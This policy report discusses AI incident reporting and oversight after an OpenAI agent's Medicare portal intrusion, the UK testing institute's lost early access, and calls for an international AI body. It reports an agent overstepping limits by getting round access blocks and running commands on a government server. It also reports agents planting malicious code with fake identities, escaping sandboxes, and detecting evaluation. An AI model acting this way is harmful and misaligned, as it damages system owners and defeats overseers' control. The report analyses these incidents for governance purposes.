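OpenAI had asked the model to research medical spending during internal training and evaluation. The model was working as an agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards of a public product. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on government e-mails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal researchers use for aggregated figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

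OpenAI described the intrusion more fully in private than in public. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by e-mail that the model could run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Two weeks later, a spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The spokesperson left out the most worrying fact, that the model had run instructions on a government server.

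The files don't appear to have included any patient details. OpenAI found no evidence that they did, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-intelligence agency, began its own forensic investigation in September. But the government has not published the full report of its review, so outsiders can't check how well the ASD's evidence supports OpenAI's account.

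### How Canberra found out

Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed an inbox that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public.

Those dates are 84 days apart, but the first is in US time and the second in Australian time, so the government heard about the intrusion just under 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it.

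Australian agencies then added to the delay. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the e-mail the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the ASD's cybersecurity centre that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the e-mail arrived. Albanese announced the intrusion from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

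Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that they had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers. He apologised for both decisions, as OpenAI had done publicly on 29 September.

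The extent of the activity on other government sites is still unclear. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described contacts with three more sites as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. One belonged to the health institute from which, according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents, refers to an OpenAI notice about a sixth. Marles may have been right about what the agents obtained, but he reassured the public before OpenAI had finished its search.

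### What Australia's legal powers achieved

In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had set out a policy of relying on existing laws to deal with AI risks. These laws gave the government very little power over OpenAI.

Privacy law was the weakest of them, because it protects personal information and nobody had found that the agent read any. It also makes the organisation that held the data, in this case Services Australia, responsible for reporting a breach. Australia's cybersecurity laws similarly require reports from owners of critical infrastructure and from businesses that pay ransoms. Neither set of laws entitled the government to OpenAI's logs of the run or to the model. The government could examine its own server to work out what the agent had done there, but not why the agent had carried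 on after being refused.

Parliament got a senior executive to answer questions in public, though it had no practical way to compel anyone to come from California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Kwon. Kwon agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia, but the committee had no way to check either company's search.

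Parliament got more documents from its own government. On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The hour-by-hour timeline comes from these messages, which also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the intrusion before they did.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who gains unauthorised access to restricted data commits the basic offence only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A model is not a legal person, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended an intrusion that the company found nearly eight weeks later. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards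 and criminal penalties*, a rewritten news report. That reason is odd because the prime minister had described the intrusion to the world's press. Several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he didn't answer directly.

The lack of a criminal investigation also limited what Australia could ask of the US government. The two countries have a treaty under which one can obtain evidence for the other, but it covers only criminal matters. Australia could therefore only make a diplomatic request, and the Trump administration already disliked Australia's rules for technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16. Albanese complained directly to Altman, the head of the company, but their conversation gave Australia no right to the company's records.

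A government can use a procurement contract to require prompt notice of incidents and a right to audit an AI service. But OpenAI was running this agent for its own purposes, so no customer's contract would have covered it. The Australian government could threaten to stop buying from OpenAI, but it also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions OpenAI's part in a Sydney data centre. Such a project gives Australia local assets to enforce a fine against, but also an investment it could lose.

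The AI Safety Institute, the body best suited to studying the model, joined the government's review but had no power to demand access. OpenAI had offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, so officials may well have seen some of its records, though OpenAI would have selected them. No public account describes Australian officials testing the model itself.

Even with full access to the records, an outside regulator would have struggled to search them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to look for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips and its own models to go through some 50 petabytes of data. A regulator could realistically examine the log of one known run, but it would have to rely on the developer to find other runs with similar incidents, or use a great deal of the developer's computing power to find them itself.

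### The changes announced in November

The government ordered a rapid review on the day of Albanese's announcement. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient and what AI companies should have to report. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the report itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

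Several of the recommendations commit the government only to considering a measure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, on mandatory reporting to a deadline, and the fourth, on protecting companies that report early. That protection would follow an existing rule limiting how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. The eighth suggests criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop that. Prosecutors would then no longer need to prove that somebody intended the intrusion. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wanted to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

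Ministers went further than the recommendations. They promised a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties and a law for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. The last duty matters most for the Medicare case because, unlike most of the EU's obligations, it could cover a model still in training.

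Australia would still be unable to inspect OpenAI's training environment in California. The AI Safety Institute is to carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff for this work would come from.

By the start of December, the government planned to introduce its bill in 2027, and OpenAI faced no penalty for the intrusion. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law.

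### Comparing the rules on reporting

OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting, so the disagreement is now mostly about the details. One way to compare the rules is to ask when each would have led to a report in the Medicare case, and who would have received it. The last column of the table uses 12 August as the date OpenAI discovered the intrusion, though it may have known earlier.

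| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Likely result in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful; if covered, a report to Brussels by 17 August |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably no report; otherwise by 27 August |
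| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer to the state | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | Probably no report; otherwise by 15 August |
| US task force statement (October 2026) | Developer, presumably to the US government | Security incidents involving its models | Not given in early accounts | Probably a report to Washington |
| British cybersecurity bill (as introduced in 2025) | Operator of an essential service to its regulator and the national cybersecurity centre | Significant cyber incident | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | No report in August, because the operator didn't know |
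| Australia's planned law | Developer to the Australian government | Security incidents, possibly including misaligned behaviour | "Rapid", with no period set | Probably a report to Canberra |

Most of these deadlines would have been short enough to bring earlier disclosure. Even California's 15 days would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its e-mail. The reporting triggers are a bigger obstacle, because California and New York designed theirs for catastrophes. California's list includes a model that deceives its own developer, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and reads some program files falls well short of that. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on grave harm, such as harm to people's health or critical infrastructure, and the model wasn't on sale in Europe.

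A better trigger for cross-border cases would be unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not it did damage. The developer can usually confirm such access from its own logs, while assessing the harm may take months and require records that only the victim has. This trigger could produce too many reports to handle, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and Services Australia needed several days to confirm a single flaw. A regulator could limit the burden by asking for a short first notice and requiring a full report only in cases it selects.

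The duty to report has to fall on the developer. Britain's bill would work for an ordinary attack that the victim detects, but Services Australia didn't know it had anything to report. Kwon similarly told the committee that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

Apart from Australia's own plan, none of these rules would guarantee that the Australian government was told about an incident. Officials in Sacramento or Brussels would decide whether to pass on the reports they received. On 9 October the new US task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. This could produce the most useful reports, because the US government has direct power over the companies, but early accounts of the statement mention no duty to warn a foreign victim. A smaller state therefore has to pass its own law or get a firm promise that the government receiving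 the reports will share them. Separate laws in dozens of countries would revive Meta's complaint about different requirements in every jurisdiction. A shared international registry, one of that autumn's proposals, could address that complaint.

Where developers send their reports also matters. OpenAI could have met a 24-hour deadline and still sent its message to an inbox that staff opened once a day. Each country needs one contact point, known to developers, with someone on duty at all hours who has the authority to alert ministers. This costs little, and a government of any size could set it up without waiting for a law.

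No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because a deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. A strict deadline on its own could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this system let the company tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing. A reporting law could require such monitoring, but a foreign regulator would also need to test the alarm, because a developer can't report an intrusion it misses.

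## September to November 2026: Britain's early access and the countries that rely on it

Most countries that want to test OpenAI's new alarm can't do it themselves, but they could use the findings of a country that can, as regulators of medicines and banks have done for decades. Britain is the obvious choice for frontier AI, because UK AISI regularly tests American models before release and publishes many of its results. In September 2026, however, Anthropic released a model that the institute had not seen. Newspapers then reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

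### How regulators of medicines and banks rely on one another

Regulatory reliance means using another country's assessment in place of one's own. Medicines regulators do this routinely. An application for a new drug can run to hundreds of thousands of pages on laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing, far more than a small agency can check. The small agency can use a larger agency's assessment and spend its own time on local conditions, such as whether the drug survives storage in a hot climate.

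Large agencies do this too. Since January 2024, companies have been able to ask Britain's medicines agency to rely on an approval they hold from one of several trusted regulators, including those of the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The agency receives the foreign assessment report along with the company's data. It aims to decide within 60 days in the simplest cases, and it can still refuse.

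The foreign report is worth relying on because the company had to provide the evidence. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA can inspect the company's factories and insist on better trials.

Thalidomide showed that a drug's sale in other countries may be poor evidence that it is safe. The sedative went on sale in 1957 in West Germany, where the law did not then require manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe. It was later sold in dozens of other countries and caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. By the time the FDA received an application in 1960, doctors in West Germany and Britain were prescribing it. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence until the link with malformations came to light in late 1961. Most American families escaped the disaster because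 the FDA had made its own decision.

Bank supervisors divide the work differently. A bank with branches abroad has a home supervisor, which licenses it and checks the finances of the whole bank. Each country where it has a branch has a host supervisor, which mostly sees that branch. The home supervisor can demand the accounts, inspect the head office and withdraw the licence. In the EU, it also chairs a group called a college, where it and the host supervisors exchange information and make some decisions jointly.

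Reliance on a home supervisor failed badly in October 2008. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had offered online savings accounts called Icesave through branches in Britain and the Netherlands. European rules let it do so on its Icelandic licence, so Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for checking that it could repay its savers. The supervisor had the legal power to do this but far too few staff for a banking system several times larger than Iceland's economy.

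When Landsbanki collapsed, Iceland's guarantee fund could not pay about 300,000 British savers and more than 100,000 Dutch ones. The British and Dutch governments compensated them and spent years trying to recover the money. Britain now expects a foreign bank that takes large amounts of ordinary people's savings to set up a separate British company, which British supervisors can control directly.

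These cases suggest five conditions for relying safely on another country's regulator:

1. The lead authority can compel the firm to hand over evidence, so its access doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firm or of another government.
2. The lead authority has enough skilled staff to use that power, which Iceland's supervisor did not.
3. The relying regulator receives the evidence and reasoning along with the verdict, early enough to act, and hears about problems that come to light later.
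4. The product that the lead authority checked is the one on sale in the relying country, where people use it in much the same way.
5. The relying regulator can still refuse the product or take it off the market.

### The model that Britain didn't get

UK AISI used to see Anthropic's models early enough to influence them. The company said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions, early safeguards and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. A test after release can still find faults, but customers already have the model by then. As recently as 16 June 2026, a minister told a House of Lords debate on artificial intelligence that the institute had been one of only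 a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the institute. British testers could use only Fable 5.1, the public version with stricter safeguards, which came out the same day.

The public record of what happened next comes mostly from four news organisations, which often relied on people they did not name:

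| Date in 2026 | News organisation | What it reported | Who stood behind the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 September | Financial Times | Anthropic had not given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release | Unnamed British officials |
| 24 September | Politico | The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed |
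| 25 September | Bloomberg | Politico's report was correct | One unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph | The US government had withdrawn the request | No public confirmation from the White House that day |
| 12 October | Bloomberg | UK AISI would keep its early access | Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, by name |

Nobody disputes that the institute did not have access to the model. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

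### Who decided, and when

The Financial Times presented the decision as Anthropic's own. Some officials in London suspected that the US government had asked for it but couldn't confirm this, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the report, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* (roughly "Anthropic denied Britain access to a new AI model"). About two weeks later, a Politico article seemed to prove them right. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

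None of these accounts gives a date for the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would put it before 1 September. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which also suggests that the request predated the newspaper reports.

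But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as Mythos 5.1's. That is odd if the policy covered every frontier model. UK AISI had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could use it. Both tests would be consistent with the White House asking for US testers to go first, rather than for exclusive access. US testers may have finished with Astra in time for Britain to test it before the launch, but not with Mythos 5.1. No source confirms this.

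Anthropic itself may also not have wanted to send its next model to the British testers straight away. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real systems in the British tests. Ticong describes one agent that tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations.

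That explanation fits less well with the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations received the model. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. The most likely cause is therefore a request from the White House, or the expectation of one, but Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

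ITPro also reports a second refusal, covering the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. It relies on Politico's report of the general request, and nobody has confirmed that the institute was denied early access to those models.

Accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had. In September, Bloomberg reported that the administration had "requested" the delay, but Business Standard ran the article under the headline *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By October, Bloomberg was describing a policy that required White House approval. The difference between a request and an order can't have meant much to Anthropic, since the government had forced it to switch off its two newest models in June. Constantin (2026) had already reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier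 AI*, that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The case for testing in the United States first

The senior official's first reason was that "they're American companies". The second, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners.

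The second reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American government software too, and officials want to fix those before more people can use the model. External testing also carries risks. In the tests that went wrong, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. If a foreign tester caused serious damage with an American model, the US government would have to deal with many of the consequences.

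But this only justifies a head start. Under the June executive order, US agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If Britain then needs two weeks, the developer must either hold the model back for up to 44 days or release it without the British test, and a company with close competitors will be tempted to do the latter. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time and agreeing to keep any serious flaws secret until the affected agencies had repaired them.

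Giving only the US agency early access could also weaken testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He didn't give figures there, but Bloomberg also describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Funding isn't the only factor, since CAISI can also run classified tests, but two good teams are still likely to find more problems than either would alone.

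British commentators disagreed about the remedy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects the US government to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. He argues that a British-led network of institutes with early access could then look to US officials like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for longer than two years "unserious".

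The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex drew the opposite lesson, that governments should make independent testing compulsory because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Compulsory testing would help with models sold in Britain, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

The British government had shown little interest in such a law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach makes sense for a hospital's scheduling tool, but a hospital regulator cannot find out what an unreleased model is able to do.

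### The reversal in October

The United States turned down a British request for special treatment in June, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, but this time Britain succeeded. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. American developers could now share unreleased models with the institute without defying the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

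Narayan's speech on 12 October is the strongest evidence of the change. He spoke of working with the US government "to retain access", which plays down the interruption. Neither government appears to have published any terms, so it isn't clear whether US agencies still get access first, how long they may take, or what would make the White House change its mind again.

Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. In the interview, which NDTV Profit carried, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

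The next two big launches confirmed what he had said. UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI also let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it the same month. The commercial restrictions had also loosened. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to companies in the United States and abroad, and some foreign companies had already got Mythos 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

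The test UK AISI missed still mattered because Mythos 5.1 showed a greater tendency than Mythos 5.2 to escape its sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems). Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. UK AISI was therefore shut out of Mythos 5.1 when an independent view of it would have been most useful.

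### What Norway can expect from Britain

On 12 November Narayan and Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement on AI in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers safety, computing equipment, defence, research and international governance. UK AISI and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's centre for AI expertise, are to share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, exchange knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks, and look for other ways to cooperate. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies are also to take part.

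Norway can therefore expect to get methods, though even this is tentative because the ministers only "committed to explore collaboration" in these areas. Norway may also get some results, since a British official could explain what a test had found as part of exchanging knowledge. But the statement contains no promise of test reports, no deadline for delivering them and no requirement that either side warn the other about a dangerous model. It doesn't mention giving Norway access to models. It creates no rights or obligations, and cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and resources.

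Britain couldn't easily have offered more. The companies that give it unreleased models presumably limit what it may pass on, and the White House had just objected to Britain seeing models too early. Promising to send Norway findings on unreleased American models could have put Britain's own access at risk again. A Norwegian official who wants to know about such a model therefore depends on British officials, who depend on the developer, which pays close attention to the US government.

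Britain has similar partnerships with other countries. In 2024 it announced agreements on AI safety with Canada and Singapore, which centred on joint research and on sharing expertise and testing methods. Such agreements are more useful to countries with their own institutes to apply the methods. The EU went directly to the developer, and its agency ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

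### How far other countries can rely on Britain

UK AISI clearly has the skilled staff that Iceland's bank supervisor lacked, but not the FDA's legal power. A drug company that withholds its trial data can't sell the drug, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and still released it on schedule. The AI Office has strong legal powers but too few people to use them. The US government has power over the companies and gets the earliest access. But it has declined to publish its framework for AI security, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), so other countries can't judge what an American review covers.

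The institute's published findings, such as those on GPT-6.2 Astra, are detailed and often very useful. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to breach. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A Kenyan or Norwegian agency could have passed on that advice the same day.

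It would have been about two weeks late, though, because OpenAI had already put the model on sale in mid-November and the institute published its findings on 1 December. The British prime minister saw them before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026, roughly "OpenAI's new AI model passes Britain's most advanced cyber test in five hours"). Foreign governments have no such right, and even British politicians can struggle to get the institute's attention. In September the committee chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that it had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet.

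The version tested also differs from the one on sale. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, so its results provide little evidence of how well those guardrails work in Norwegian. AI models may also detect that they are being tested, a difficulty that medicines regulators don't have with drugs. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model, and said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

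A country that relies on Britain keeps the legal right to ban a model after a bad British report, but using that right would be disruptive. When a medicines agency refuses a drug, patients can usually take another, whereas a government that bans a model might have to remove it from thousands of businesses at once.

Other governments can therefore use Britain's findings more safely as warnings than as evidence that a model is safe. If UK AISI reports that a model can break into company networks, they can act on that without knowing every detail of the test. If it publishes nothing, the model may be harmless, but the institute may also have lacked access or not be free to say what it found. Other countries learned that it had not had early access to Mythos 5.1 only because officials talked to a newspaper.

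Britain could remove some of that doubt by publishing a list of which major models it has and has not tested before release. Norway could reasonably ask for this under the November statement. The list needn't reveal results or confidential details, and Norwegian regulators would at least know when Britain had not tested a model that Norwegian companies were about to use.

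## September to December 2026: calls for an international oversight body

Such a list would help Norway, but it could only include models that American developers and the White House let Britain test. Norway was also pursuing a plan that depended less on one ally. On 21 September 2026, its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at the United Nations for common safety rules and possibly an international institution to oversee frontier AI. A month later, thirty countries supported the appeal, but not the United States or China, where such an institution would do most of its work.

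### What Norway and Finland asked for

Støre was reacting to warnings from inside the AI companies. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, he argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026, roughly "AI warnings have Støre phoning abroad"), governments would have stepped in. The text he and Stubb released, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

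1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

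The first signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, none of which is a developer state. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, and the others include Australia, Canada, Iceland, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore and South Africa. Some news reports counted 21 countries, perhaps because two Finnish leaders signed.

The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Five members of the network of national testing institutes had signed (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission) and five had not (Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States).

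By 22 October the number of countries had grown to 30, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026, roughly "Minister Fidan attends meeting on control of frontier AI models"). Romania was probably one of the new countries, since its foreign minister attended the follow-up meeting.

The text doesn't define the capability thresholds, say who counts as a qualified evaluator, or explain how much access is sufficient. It calls on companies to make testing mandatory, but only governments can make it compulsory. It also sets no deadline or budget. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action", though a promising one.

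It also omits the prohibitions that campaigners had asked for a year earlier. Gizmodo reported that campaigners calling for international "red lines" in September 2025 wanted a list of prohibited uses and behaviours, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. Of these, Norway and Finland kept the verification and the possible body. Leaving out the prohibitions probably made it easier to sign, but inspectors need to know which uses and behaviours to look for.

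Testing before deployment would also have come too late to protect the Australian health portal, because OpenAI had not yet deployed the model that broke into it. The appeal mentions AI systems that have bypassed testing safeguards, but it doesn't call for checks on how companies contain models during training.

### What has followed

Støre and Stubb held a first online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (roughly "Artificial intelligence, a foreign and security policy priority"). National experts are to study possible international mechanisms next.

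Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, made two proposals at the meeting that were more specific than the original text. He wanted to open the network of testing institutes to every willing country and have governments recognise one another's safety evaluations. Opening the network would give more countries the shared testing methods. Mutual recognition would be riskier, for the same reasons that relying on Britain is risky.

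Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme, modelled on aviation, for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* quotes him as wanting lessons from governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models. Many of these users are local, so 30 countries could start the scheme without developers' help. If the water company in the invented example reported its leaked records, regulators elsewhere could check whether similar agents had leaked records too. But the pilot would miss an intrusion like Australia's unless the developer took part, because the victim hadn't noticed it.

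The appeal also came up at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish ministry described the main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly, which is still far from a draft treaty.

### What each task would require of the two powers

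Of the proposed institution's possible functions, setting standards would need the least help from Washington or Beijing. Thirty governments could agree on how to test a model for hacking skills, starting from the network's joint guidance. Getting developers to follow the standard would be harder. Companies that sell in the EU already have legal duties there, but any stricter rule would need a law in the developer's own country or customers who insist on it.

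An institution could also do some verification without permission, by comparing companies' published safety reports with their promises and testing any model whose weights are public. Deeper checks would need the company's consent or an order under American or Chinese law. Export controls could be another obstacle, since a ban on foreign users like the one in June would cover most of an international inspectorate's staff.

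Even convening states, which may look like the easiest task, requires someone to know that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose governments had agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a hard simulated company network without help. GPT-6.2 Astra would have triggered a meeting, but governments relying on UK AISI's published findings would have met only after its release. To meet earlier, they would have needed a confidential warning from OpenAI, Britain or the United States.

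### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The usual model for such an institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks that parallel the IAEA's: developing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting frontier AI projects, and helping countries share in the research and benefits.

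Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The country declares how much it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration by counting, taking samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency then wrote an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept the protocol.

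The treaty doesn't require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They have made voluntary agreements that let the agency choose which civilian facilities to inspect from a list they provide. The American agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance.

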